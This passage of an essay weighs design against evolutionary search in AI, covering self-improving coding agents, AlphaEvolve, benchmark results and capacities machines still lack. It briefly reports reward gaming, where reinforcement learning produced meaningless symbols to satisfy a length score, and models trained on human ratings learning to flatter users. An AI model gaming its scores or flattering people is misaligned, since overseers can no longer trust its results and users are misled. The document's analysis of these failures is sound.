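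The search started with one simple agent, which consisted of the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. It kept an archive of working agents and repeated these steps 80 times:

1. Choose a parent from the archive, with a preference for agents that score well and have few working children.
2. Have the parent examine records of its own performance, propose a new feature and write it into a copy of its code.
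3. Test the new agent on 10 programming tasks and, if it can still edit code, on 50 more. Test the most promising agents on 200 tasks in all.
4. Keep the new agent if it can still edit code, even if it does worse than its parent.

On SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, the share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, a separate run raised it from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best agents could view part of a file instead of all of it, replace specific text, and make several attempts and choose among them.

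Zhang and colleagues tested which parts of the search helped by running two reduced versions of their system. In one, the original agent made all the changes, so improved agents didn't help to build later ones. The other had no archive, and each change built on the latest version that could still edit code. Both did worse than the full system. But a full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000 and took two weeks, while a run of either reduced version cost about $10,000. Some of the full system's advantage may therefore come from the extra spending, although the agents in the first reduced version had largely stopped improving.

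The evolved agent performed about as well as agents designed by people. Using the same language model on the same 200 SWE-bench tasks, the best openly available human-designed agent checked by the benchmark's organisers solved 51%. Some commercial agents did better than the evolved agent on that benchmark. On Polyglot, the evolved agent did much better than Aider, which programmers had been improving for over a year.

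Automated search therefore roughly matched skilled people, at a cost that would not pay many of them for long. None of its discoveries would surprise a programmer, though, and Claude's training text probably contained similar ideas. The improvements also carried over to other settings, though not equally well. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent from the SWE-bench run solved 59.5% of tasks, compared with 19% for the original agent. The best agent from the Polyglot run scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20% for the original agent.

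Newer systems let the search change more of itself or choose parents differently. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which estimates how promising an agent is from its clade (the agent and all its descendants). It also describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a problem. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the Hyperagents system can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself, and its performance improved in several domains.

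### What people supplied

All of these systems combine search with design and learning.

| System | What the search could change | Score | Starting point | Source of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategies (Qiu and colleagues) | Weights of a language model | Reward on puzzles | A trained model | Random numbers |
| DiscoRL | Weights of the network that defines the loss | Rewards in games | Random weights | Gradients |
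| AlphaEvolve | Blocks of code that the user marks | A function that the user writes | A simple working program | Gemini language models |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's own code | Programming tasks | An agent with two tools | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |

Only the evolution strategies rely on blind variation, and they start from a trained model. AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine use language models to propose changes, and those models learned from human writing by gradient descent. DiscoRL starts from random weights, but people designed its agents and chose its environments, including games that other people had already built with scores.

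Writing a good scoring function can take longer than running the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve, found that the experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would guide it to valid solutions. Users must also supply code for AlphaEvolve to improve, and this code should already give correct results, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*.

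The score has to be quick to compute, because the system computes it for every variant. Novikov and colleagues count automatic scoring as AlphaEvolve's key advantage but also as a limitation, since it rules out tasks that need manual experiments. If engineers wanted a robot that could tidy any kitchen, and each attempt took an hour, testing a thousand variants ten times each would take a single robot more than a year without a break.

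The score also has to be reliable. In another experiment, Qiu and colleagues rewarded a language model for brief answers, scoring each one only by how much its length differed from that of the shortest correct answer. For "Name one primary color", the shortest correct answer was "Red", so any three characters would have earned full marks. Under some settings, reinforcement learning produced short strings of meaningless symbols. Evolution strategies didn't, perhaps because they favour weights whose close neighbours also score well, but nothing in the score prevented them from doing so.

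Natural selection worked without anyone writing a score, because animals that failed to survive and reproduce left no descendants. Engineers who want common sense or good judgement have no equally simple test. If they use a narrow benchmark instead, the search may produce a system that passes it without having the capacity. Where nobody can score a capacity easily and reliably, today's search methods have much the same trouble as today's design methods, and they usually need more trials.

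### The case for open-ended search

Some researchers think we should stop aiming the search at a fixed goal. *The Case for Evolution in Engineering Brains* (Stanley, 2013) argues that evolutionary algorithms are essential for designing brain-like architectures. Kenneth Stanley, a computer scientist, suspected that some subtleties of real brains are too delicate for people to reproduce without evolution. In 2019, Jeff Clune, a senior member of the Darwin Gödel Machine team, proposed AI-generating algorithms, which would learn the architectures, learning rules and training environments and leave as little as possible to human design.

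Their case rests largely on stepping stones, inventions that turn out to be useful for something nobody had in mind. Zhang and colleagues give the example of the transformer, now used in most language models, which built on years of earlier work on other networks and on attention. A search that keeps only what scores best today would throw away many stepping stones. An open-ended search keeps anything new and interesting, as evolution kept many different species. It may also let the tasks change along with the solutions.

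The Darwin Gödel Machine offers some support. Two ancestors of its best SWE-bench agent, at steps 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A search that kept only improvements would have discarded both. But a score of about 40% on 60 tasks varies by around six percentage points by chance, so a small drop doesn't show that an agent was worse. The version without an archive is also a weak comparison, because it had to build on its latest agent even when an earlier one was better. Its failure shows the value of being able to return to earlier agents, which a search that always returned to its best agent could also do.

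Another reply is that all these gains came inside frameworks that people designed. The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change its language model, its benchmarks or its rules for keeping agents and choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that later versions could retrain the model or invent their own tasks. Hyperagents has already put one part of the framework under the system's control, so a defender of search can argue that the human share is shrinking.

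The reply is right about the evidence so far, which suggests that progress has come from searches with such a framework. But it doesn't refute the idea, because nobody has run an open-ended search without one on anything like evolution's scale. A search that invents its own tasks still needs a way to tell interesting novelties from pointless ones. Many recent systems use a language model to judge this, which brings in human taste through the model's training text.

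### When AI systems run the trials

AI companies now use their models to do some of their research. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work as of August, up from under 1% in February. People supervise the work. Anthropic produced these figures itself, using its own models for the ratings, so they are weaker evidence than an outside measurement.

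These measurements also show who does the work, but not whether the work is design or search. Claude could choose an experiment because it has good reason to expect a gain, as an engineer would, or it could try a hundred variations and keep the best. Yandex's engineers did some of both when they built their language model.

A language model's explanation for a change doesn't settle whether it was designing or searching. In an example from Novikov and colleagues, a model suggests a different optimiser for an image classifier and explains that it usually works better. A model can produce a plausible explanation like this, which sounds like design, even when the change was merely common in its training data. The number of attempts the model needs is better evidence, as is whether a more capable model needs fewer.

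On that evidence, these systems are becoming more like designers. FunSearch needed millions of suggestions, and larger language models didn't help it. AlphaEvolve needs thousands and does better with better models. The comparison is rough, because AlphaEvolve also gives its models more context and evolves longer programs. Still, if knowledge about what is likely to work keeps reducing the number of trials needed, the remaining capacities are less likely to require a search on evolution's scale, even if people do less and less of the designing.

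Producing ideas faster doesn't make them cheap to test. AlphaEvolve found ways to speed up the training of the language models it runs on, but testing a new design at full size still takes a training run that costs millions of dollars. An automated researcher would therefore have to rely mostly on small trials, as human researchers do, and would run the same risk of being misled by them.

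## How capacities once missing from AI were obtained

Experiments that compare design with search mostly use small tasks. AI's largest successes came outside such experiments, as universities and companies pursued whatever looked promising, so their history is observational evidence. We can learn from it how engineers obtained a capacity, but not whether another method would have produced the capacity sooner or for less money.

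The table covers five capacities that someone thought machines would not reach, or not soon. The last two dates come from FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of hard math problems, and ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded.

| Capacity | Who doubted it | When machines reached it | What people designed | What the system learned | Evolutionary-style search |
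|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | Hubert Dreyfus, 1965 | 2012 (AlexNet) | Convolutional layers, training goal, labelled photographs | 60 million weights | None |
| Go | Piet Hut, 1997 | 2016 (AlphaGo) | Look-ahead through moves, networks to guide it, practice against itself | Which moves are promising and who is winning | None in AlphaGo, a trace in its successor |
| Fluent language | Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, 1960 | About 2020 (GPT-3) | Transformer, next-token prediction | 175 billion weights | None |
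| Research-level mathematics | Terence Tao, 2024 | 2026 (GPT-6 Astra) | A language model, and rewards for answers a computer can check | Weights, including habits of reasoning | No known role, though AlphaEvolve used it on other problems |
| Working out an unfamiliar game | ARC Prize, 2026 | 2026 (GPT-6 Astra) | The same model, and software that manages its memory | Weights, and the rules of each game as it plays | No known role, though others used it on earlier ARC puzzles |

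Dreyfus held that pattern recognition depends on human ways of taking in a scene that digital computers could not copy, such as separating what matters from what doesn't. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet by gradient descent on 1.2 million labelled photographs. In that year's ImageNet contest, AlexNet's top five guesses did not include the right label for 15.3% of the test photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

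Hut, an astrophysicist who liked Go, told The New York Times that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at the game. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 19 years later. A Go player has about 250 legal moves per turn, compared with about 35 in chess, so looking four moves ahead means considering nearly 4 billion sequences instead of 1.5 million. AlphaGo had to examine only a small fraction of the possible sequences because its networks guided the search. One learned from 30 million positions in games between people to suggest moves, and another learned from AlphaGo's games against itself to estimate who was winning. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. It replaced its current network only when a newer one won at least 55% of their games. This is a form of selection, but gradient descent had produced the newer network, and DeepMind later dropped the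 selection step.

Bar-Hillel imagined a story about a child looking for a toy box, with the sentence "The box was in the pen." Translating it correctly requires knowing that a toy box fits in a playpen and not in a writing pen. He concluded that good automatic translation would require something like a universal encyclopaedia inside the machine, and he thought that was hopeless. Today's language models handle the sentence easily. Bar-Hillel was right that translation needs a great deal of knowledge about the world, but he wrongly assumed that people would have to write it in, when a network could learn it by predicting text.

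Hut made a similar mistake by assuming that a computer had to examine all the sequences, which he rightly thought impossible. Both doubters were right that the methods of the time would fail, but people then found other methods. This favours the weaker reading of the argument from past success, which relies on research finding new methods. Neither case suggests that a search on evolution's scale was necessary.

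### Mathematics at research level

A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, saw a sample in 2024 and expected such problems to remain beyond AI for at least several years. In *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026 that the best score on Tier 4, the hardest level, was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had since reached 97.6%. Astra then solved the last problem still unsolved by any AI system, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning too easy to separate the best models.

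Those two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice in May 2026 that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, appeared in June and addressed errors in 42% of the problems. According to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, leaving 43.

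However, the corrections can't explain most of the rise. The best system of July 2025 scored 5% on 50 problems, which means two or three right answers. Even if all of those were among the 31 problems that needed no repair, it solved at most a tenth of the 31, while Astra missed about one problem in all.

OpenAI also supports the benchmark, so evidence from elsewhere would be useful. Unsolved problems are a good source because no answer can have leaked into the training text. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), OpenAI credits an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with proving the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks of points and lines. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a more systematic test, made up of 68 problems that were open in August 2026. Epoch AI's collaborators have stated them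 in Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof. Mathematicians' use of AI is further evidence. In *AI in math*, Epoch AI reports that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research.

A solver of set problems might still be poor at deciding which problems are worth setting, and FrontierMath doesn't test that.

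### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games played on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player must explore, form an idea of how the game works, guess what counts as winning and plan. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to make each game different from existing games and from the others in the set.

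The score rewards efficiency. If a typical good human player needs h actions to finish a level and the machine needs a, the machine's score for that level is

(h / a)²,

with a limit on the credit for beating people. A machine that takes twice as many actions as the person therefore gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth only 1/15 of the total, so a machine that matched people on the first level of every game and then got stuck would score 6.7%.

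According to the April revision of the paper, the best model at the release in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. At least two of the ten human testers had completed each game, but this does not mean that any person could finish them all.

Less than six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came from the harness, the software that relays the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also kept Astra's earlier reasoning between moves and condensed long histories, using features that OpenAI supplies.

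OpenAI had argued for such features in July, when they tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a common approach without any company's special settings keeps the comparison fair. The 62.7% is the better figure for comparing Astra with other models under common conditions. But the system OpenAI sells retains its recent reasoning, as people do, so 99.9% is a reasonable estimate of what that system can do in these games.

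Letting a model keep its own reasoning is different from giving it strategies written by people. ARC Prize's designers tested a harness with such strategies, which researchers had built for a few of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. Much of the intelligence behind the high score came from the people who wrote the harness.

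Other companies have since caught up. By 20 November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The same list has GPT-6 at 99.95%, so these figures should be compared with the Provider Adapter score, not with the 62.7% score.

Luck and brute force are unlikely to explain these scores. The designers required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, and Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It wrote down the rules of each game in its own shorthand, which nobody had to program, and used those rules to plan. The 99.9% run was expensive, at about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game.

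### Where search led for a while

ARC-AGI-1, the older set of ARC puzzles, is a rare case where both search and learning have been tried on the same task. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns one grid into the other. The winner of a 2020 contest with 913 teams solved about 20% of the puzzles by brute force, using a program that tried combinations of operations from a hand-written library. This approach dominated for three more years.

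Language models did far worse at first, and Chollet recalled that they took four years to go from 0% to 5% (quoted in Willison, 2024). Then OpenAI's o3, which worked through a problem at length before answering, scored 75.7% in December 2024, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Chollet said that everyone's intuitions about AI would need updating.

Search over programs was ahead of learning for several years before learning overtook it. In 2022, someone applying the fourth test for a counter-case might have concluded that this capacity needed search. That search tried combinations from a fixed library instead of breeding better ones, so it wasn't evolutionary. ARC Prize describes later, evolutionary versions by Jeremy Berman and Eric Pang, who each used a language model to write candidate solutions, then improved them over several rounds in response to a score. By then the language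 model had become the main source of ideas.

The contests were a kind of evolutionary search, with teams as the source of variation. In 2025, 1,455 teams submitted about 15,000 entries for the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Organisers scored each entry as a whole, and the best scored 24%. Later teams could study the winning entries and build on them. But as in Yandex's trials, the variants came from people who had reasons for trying them.

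### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the reinforcement learning pioneer Rich Sutton argues from AI's history that general methods that use more computation have far outperformed methods that rely on human knowledge of the problem. He attributes this to computation getting steadily cheaper. Expert knowledge gives a researcher a quick gain, but far more computing power becomes available in slightly more time than a typical project takes, and a program full of special rules often can't use it well.

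His examples include the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching deeply through possible moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical methods that did more computation beat methods built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. In vision, neural networks later replaced the detectors that researchers had designed for edges and other features.

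If Sutton is right, engineers shouldn't expect to design the missing capacities one at a time, with one module for space, say, and another for other people's intentions. He thinks the contents of minds are too complex for that, and that people should build in only the methods that let a machine discover such things for itself.

Sutton's lesson gives no reason to prefer evolution to a general method that gets the same result with less computation. He names search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computation, but the search in his examples looks through moves in a game rather than evolving better players. The learning in his modern examples used gradient descent, and people designed both the learning rules and the ways of searching through moves. The lesson doesn't count against evolutionary algorithms either, because they are also general methods that can use more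 computation.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks objects that Sutton underrates what people still build into AI systems. His example is the convolutional network, which is designed to look for the same patterns all over an image. Brooks says that making a network also learn to do this would increase the computation by many orders of magnitude. Sutton does mention convolution, but as one of the few built-in ideas that modern networks keep.

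In 2020, Google researchers compared convolutional networks with transformers, which lack the convolutional networks' designed bias. The transformers did worse after training on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs and slightly better after training on 300 million. The designed bias helped a lot when data was scarce, and hardly at all once there was enough data to learn it. The Bitter Lesson therefore depends on a supply of data as well as computation. Sutton's history is a weak guide to capacities for which there is little data, and built-in structure may help far more with those, whether it is designed or found by search.

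### Targets, leaks and strange defeats

Companies tend to target benchmarks that matter to them, and they can raise their scores without improving the underlying capacity as much. ARC Prize believes this happened to its earlier puzzles, perhaps by accident. A developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning, until hardly any new puzzle differs much from those the model has already seen. While solving one of ARC Prize's puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 used their standard code for colours, although its instructions mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark.

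The November results fit this suspicion. Thinking Machines' model Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Some drop was likely, because the games in ARC-AGI-3 test more than the puzzles in the earlier two, including exploration and memory. But anyone who took the first two scores as proof of a general skill at working out rules would have expected a much higher score on the third.

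ARC-AGI-3's designers tried to prevent a repeat by making the private games differ from the public ones. That protects against training on the public set, but less well against a company that trains on thousands of varied games it builds itself. The leading models also don't seem to have improved as much elsewhere. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) notes that GPT-6.2 Astra's coding score on one independent index matched its predecessor's, and that users complained of odd questions and repeated steps during long tasks.

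A program that plays better than any person can still have serious weaknesses. In 2022 and 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any person. Their program won more than 97% of its games by letting KataGo build a ring of stones and then surrounding the ring, which KataGo did not defend against. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 games out of 15. Image recognition held up better under a similar check. When Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test photographs for ImageNet in 2019, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the networks that did better on the original photographs also did better on the new ones.

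Brooks (2015) warned in *Mistaking Performance For Competence* that this confusion misleads people about AI's promise. When a person plays Go at championship level, we know what else they can do, and we expect the same of a machine that plays as well, though it may not be able to do those things. The five successes are real, but each is a little narrower than its name suggests. ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but doesn't claim that the model has general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and definite endings.

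### A list made after the fact

The table's rows were chosen after the machines had succeeded, so it leaves out the doubts that have held up so far. The defenders' reply to critics such as Dreyfus leaves them out too.

A fairer test uses predictions made before the outcome was known. In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion, prove an important new theorem, compose music that critics valued and provide the form for most theories in psychology. Whether the music and psychology predictions came true is debatable, but the other two have clear dates. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, which had been open since the 1930s, and in 1997 a computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. In this small sample, the optimists were right that machines would achieve these things, but it took almost thirty years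 longer than they predicted.

FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3 have the same advantage, because their designers published the tests before any machine could pass them. Lukas Donkers, a developer of the ARC-AGI-3 games, told Push to Talk in advance that a perfect score would not mean general intelligence. Publishing a list early removes the bias of hindsight. But benchmark designers have to pick something they can score, and chess and theorems have exact answers too, so these lists are still biased towards whatever is easy to measure.

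### Records, scores and cheap practice

For all five capacities, a computer can score an attempt, or at least a useful part of it, almost instantly. For example, it can count the stones on a Go board or detect the end of a level. Systems for image recognition, language and mathematics also had enormous records of human work to draw on. AlphaGo started from such a record too, but its successor did without one.

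Practice was also fast when the machine had to learn by acting. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many. ARC-AGI-3's software runs at 1,000 frames a second or more, so a million actions can take as little as 17 minutes, whereas a robot has to practise in real time.

The unfamiliar games are a partial exception, because there was no public record of anyone playing the private ones. The games' designers had argued in the spring that models could reason well only in fields where they had broad knowledge and exact feedback. Astra's success makes knowledge of the particular field look less necessary, though the model had been trained on a lot of text about games and may also have been trained by playing similar ones. Its success doesn't show that models can do without feedback, since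 the software signals every completed level.

This matters for hypothesis B from the earlier example, that present methods can produce only capacities with abundant records and easy scoring. A defender of B can drop the requirement for abundant records and keep the one for easy scoring. The revised hypothesis predicts all five successes about as well as the hypothesis that general methods can produce most capacities, so we can't use those successes to decide between the two.

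Judging by past cases, progress will be slower and more expensive where records, scores and easy practice are missing, but it will not necessarily fail, because people have often supplied what was missing. ImageNet existed only because researchers paid thousands of people over the internet to label photographs. Lean lets a computer check proofs that once took a referee months. Conversation had no score, so developers asked people to rank a model's answers and trained a second network to predict the rankings. This method turned language models into useful assistants, but it also taught them to flatter users, because people tend to rank flattering answers highly.

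A substitute score is hardest to make when nobody can tell for years whether a decision was good, as in raising a child or running an institution. None of the five successes involved tasks like these, and evolutionary-style search would also need a score for such tasks.

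## Capacities still missing, tested as counter-cases

A list of successes is biased, so we should look just as closely at the capacities machines still lack. A critic of the argument from past success could point to four: learning that lasts after training ends, handling varied objects in unfamiliar places, solving visual puzzles that young children find easy, and reproducing an animal's behaviour from a map of its nervous system.

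The table gives a verdict on each of the four tests for a counter-case. A "yes" in any column strengthens the critic's argument.

| Candidate | Real and measurable? | Tried at the scale of vision and language? | Unexplained by missing data, sensors or hardware? | Has search succeeded where design failed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting learning | Yes | Partly | Mostly | No |
| Handling unfamiliar objects | Yes | Not yet | Unclear | No |
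| Children's visual puzzles | Yes | Only recently | Mostly not | No |
| Behaviour from a wiring diagram | Yes, but it is not a capacity that machines lack | No | No | No |

### Learning that lasts

People learn all their lives, but a language model's weights normally stay fixed once training ends. The model could be trained further on what it encounters, but new training tends to overwrite what a network has already learned, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to single digits and then to add two. It lost most of its ability to add one soon after the second round began.

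A network with only two weights, a and b, shows why this happens. For inputs x and y, the output is ax + by, and both weights start at 0.

1. Train the network to answer 2 when x = 1 and y = 1. Both weights affect the answer equally, so gradient descent raises them equally, to a = 1 and b = 1.
2. Train it to answer 3 when x = 1 and y = 0. Now b has no effect on the answer, so gradient descent changes only a, which rises to 3.
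3. Ask the first question again. The answer is 3 + 1 = 4, which is wrong.

The weights a = 3 and b = −1 would answer both questions correctly, so the network could represent both answers. Gradient descent missed these weights because the loss in step 2 covered only the second question. It finds them if the two examples alternate. Developers do the same on a large scale when they mix old text into new training data, but doing this after every conversation would be very expensive.

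In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much current systems lack. They define artificial general intelligence as matching the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult, and divide it into ten abilities worth 10 points each. One is long-term memory storage, which is tested with tasks such as naming someone the system met yesterday or describing the main conflict in a film it saw last weekend. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 points in total and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57, but both got 0 for long-term storage. The scores are fairly coarse because people assess the tasks by hand, and newer models have since replaced both systems.

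How much one zero matters depends on how the scores are combined. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) reports the same zeros but also combines scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them instead of adding them. GPT-5's four working-memory scores, for example, are 100, 0, 25 and 50. Their ordinary average is 43.8, but the paper's geometric version is 1.9. The lower figure makes sense only if strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in another.

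Current products try to make up for the missing memory by keeping notes that the model can look up and by giving it a long context, meaning the text it can take into account at once. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) describes many models as relying on long context or retrieval "to fake persistence". That seems too dismissive for facts, because a written fact is as good as a remembered one, provided that the model looks it up. GPT-6 Astra relied on notes and its own earlier reasoning to master unfamiliar games without any change to its weights.

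Notes are a poorer substitute for skills than for memories of events. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events. Yet over three days he got steadily better at tracing a star he could see only in a mirror, without remembering that he had tried it before. A model with notes has the opposite problem, because it can look up what happened but must rebuild any skill from a description.

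Context also runs out. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, and people speak roughly 16,000 words a day, so one person's speech would fill a million-token context window in about seven weeks. Notes and long context therefore provide memory for what a system can write down and find again, but only a substitute for memory of anything else.

Designers have proposed remedies that change the weights themselves. In 2025, Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google described one called Nested Learning, in which different parts of a network learn at different speeds. The periods in this example are invented:

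1. Divide part of the network into three blocks, each with its own weights.
2. Let the first block update every 10 tokens, the second every 1,000 and the third every 100,000.
3. As the model reads, add up the gradients for each block. When a block's period of C tokens ends, replace its weights w with w − η × (the sum of the last C gradients), and start again.
4. Pass each token through all three blocks, so that the answer can draw on both recent and older learning.

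During a 50,000-token conversation, the first block changes 5,000 times, the second 50 times and the third not at all. If the conversation overwrites something in the first block, the third still has it. The third block later combines gradients from many conversations, so a fact that keeps coming up has more influence than a passing remark. This should slow forgetting, but the third block can still lose old knowledge over a long enough period.

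Google's team used this principle to build Hope, a model with up to 1.3 billion parameters. It did somewhat better than standard designs of the same size at predicting text and finding details in long documents. These results are encouraging but don't show that the method would let a model build up skills over months of work.

Lasting learning is a real capacity, and testers can measure it by questioning the model again a week later. It is less clear whether engineers have tried hard enough to build it. Researchers have studied forgetting for decades, but mostly in small networks, and Hope had about a sixtieth as many parameters as Yandex's model. Companies also have reasons not to release a model that learns from everyone. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from Twitter users in 2016, was posting racist messages within a day.

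A lack of data is a weak explanation for this missing capacity, because chatbots already take part in an enormous number of conversations. Hardware limits are a slightly better explanation. A separate copy of Yandex's model for each user would take up 160 gigabytes, though developers can store a much smaller set of changes instead. This capacity is the strongest of the four candidate counter-cases, and it would be stronger if a large, well-funded attempt failed.

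### Handling unfamiliar objects

For decades, robots have done repetitive work in factories, where every part arrives in the same place. Clearing a stranger's kitchen table is much harder for them.

In 2025, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab independently tested π0-FAST-DROID, a program trained by the company Physical Intelligence that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. In more than 300 trials in surroundings new to the program, it succeeded roughly 20 to 50% of the time on simple tasks. It sometimes froze partway through, and it had trouble judging heights.

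Longer tasks are harder because errors add up. If a robot completes each step 90% of the time, it will complete ten steps in a row only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, organised by researchers at Stanford, teams competed on 50 simulated household tasks, many of them several minutes long. The winner scored 26%, even with partial credit for unfinished tasks.

Robots have probably improved since then, and some of the capacities they need certainly have. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and five other general-purpose models on 55 vision benchmarks. Astra completed 78% of the navigation tasks in simulated rooms, using only a first-person view and no map. It also scored 82.3% on questions about scenes a robot might face, compared with 78.5% for a specialist robotics model.

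Astra was much worse at precise measurement. When it reconstructed the shape of a scene from several pictures, its error was about 2.3 times that of a specialist system. A robot can reach a table with only a rough idea of where a cup stands, but it may need millimetre accuracy to pick the cup up. Robots can use depth sensors or specialist software for this, so it needn't be a lasting obstacle.

Hardware explains some of the gap. Rodney Brooks argued in 2025 that today's humanoid robots won't become dexterous by watching videos of people, because the videos leave out touch. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. Most robot hands have few sensors or none, so they lack the information a person uses to find keys in a pocket by feel.

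But hardware can't explain all of it. The BEHAVIOR teams had 10,000 recordings to learn from of people completing the same tasks by controlling the simulated robot remotely, so the robot's body was good enough for those tasks. The same check is possible with a real robot. If a remote operator who sees only through the robot's cameras can fold a shirt and the robot's own program can't, the failure comes from the program.

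The amount of data is harder to assess. Someone reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 100,000 years to read the 17.5 trillion tokens that Yandex used. In November 2025, the company Generalist AI said it had collected 270,000 hours (only 31 years) of people and robots handling things, one of the largest collections any company had announced. More variety does seem to help. Physical Intelligence reported in 2025 that after training in about 100 different places, a robot did almost as well in a new home as one that had trained in that home.

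Compared with a child's experience, though, 270,000 hours is a lot, about 30 times as long as a two-year-old has been awake. Quantity alone therefore doesn't explain why robots still handle objects less well than toddlers do. But the recordings differ in kind from a toddler's experience, because toddlers choose what to grab, feel it slip and try again. Nobody has yet given a robot with comparable hands as much of that experience as a toddler gets, so the third test has no clear result. The second test has a clearer one, because far less effort has so far gone into robotic handling than into language.

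### Puzzles for young children

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents 388 visual puzzles of the kinds found in textbooks and tests for children under 12. The puzzles need almost no language or knowledge. In one, the solver follows tangled lines to find which coloured bin each piece of rubbish will reach. In others, the solver counts the blocks in a pile or finds two patterns that are the same. Sixteen adults and the leading AI models of January 2026 answered all the puzzles.

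| Puzzle | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a maze | 95.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| Connect the lines | 89.5% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Count blocks in three dimensions | 100% | 20.5% | 15.9% |
| Find the same pattern | 80.0% | 14.7% | 8.8% |
| All 22 types | 94.1% | 49.7% | 34.4% |

Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of the puzzles to 80 children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12. Most of the models did worse than the average three-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro did better than the three-year-olds but scored about 20 percentage points below the six-year-olds. The children all came from one school and answered only 20 questions, so these comparisons are less reliable than the one with adults.

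In one family of models, going from 4 billion to 235 billion parameters raised the score only from 14.6% to 22.2%. Chen and colleagues think the models lose information by turning shapes into words. When Gemini described a tangled line as a series of turns, it switched to the wrong line at a crossing.

Chen and colleagues tested image generators, which can draw an answer instead of describing it, on 280 of the puzzles. The best generator solved 18.3% overall and none of the mazes. Having to answer in words is therefore unlikely to be the whole problem, though these generators may also have been weaker at reasoning in general.

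Following a line is awkward for a system that takes in a whole picture at once. In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert proved that a single-layer network whose units each take input from only a limited number of points cannot determine in general whether a figure is one piece. A step-by-step procedure can do this easily by starting at one point and moving along the figure. People seem to do something similar. In 1980s experiments, they took longer to decide whether two points lay on the same curve when the points were farther apart along it.

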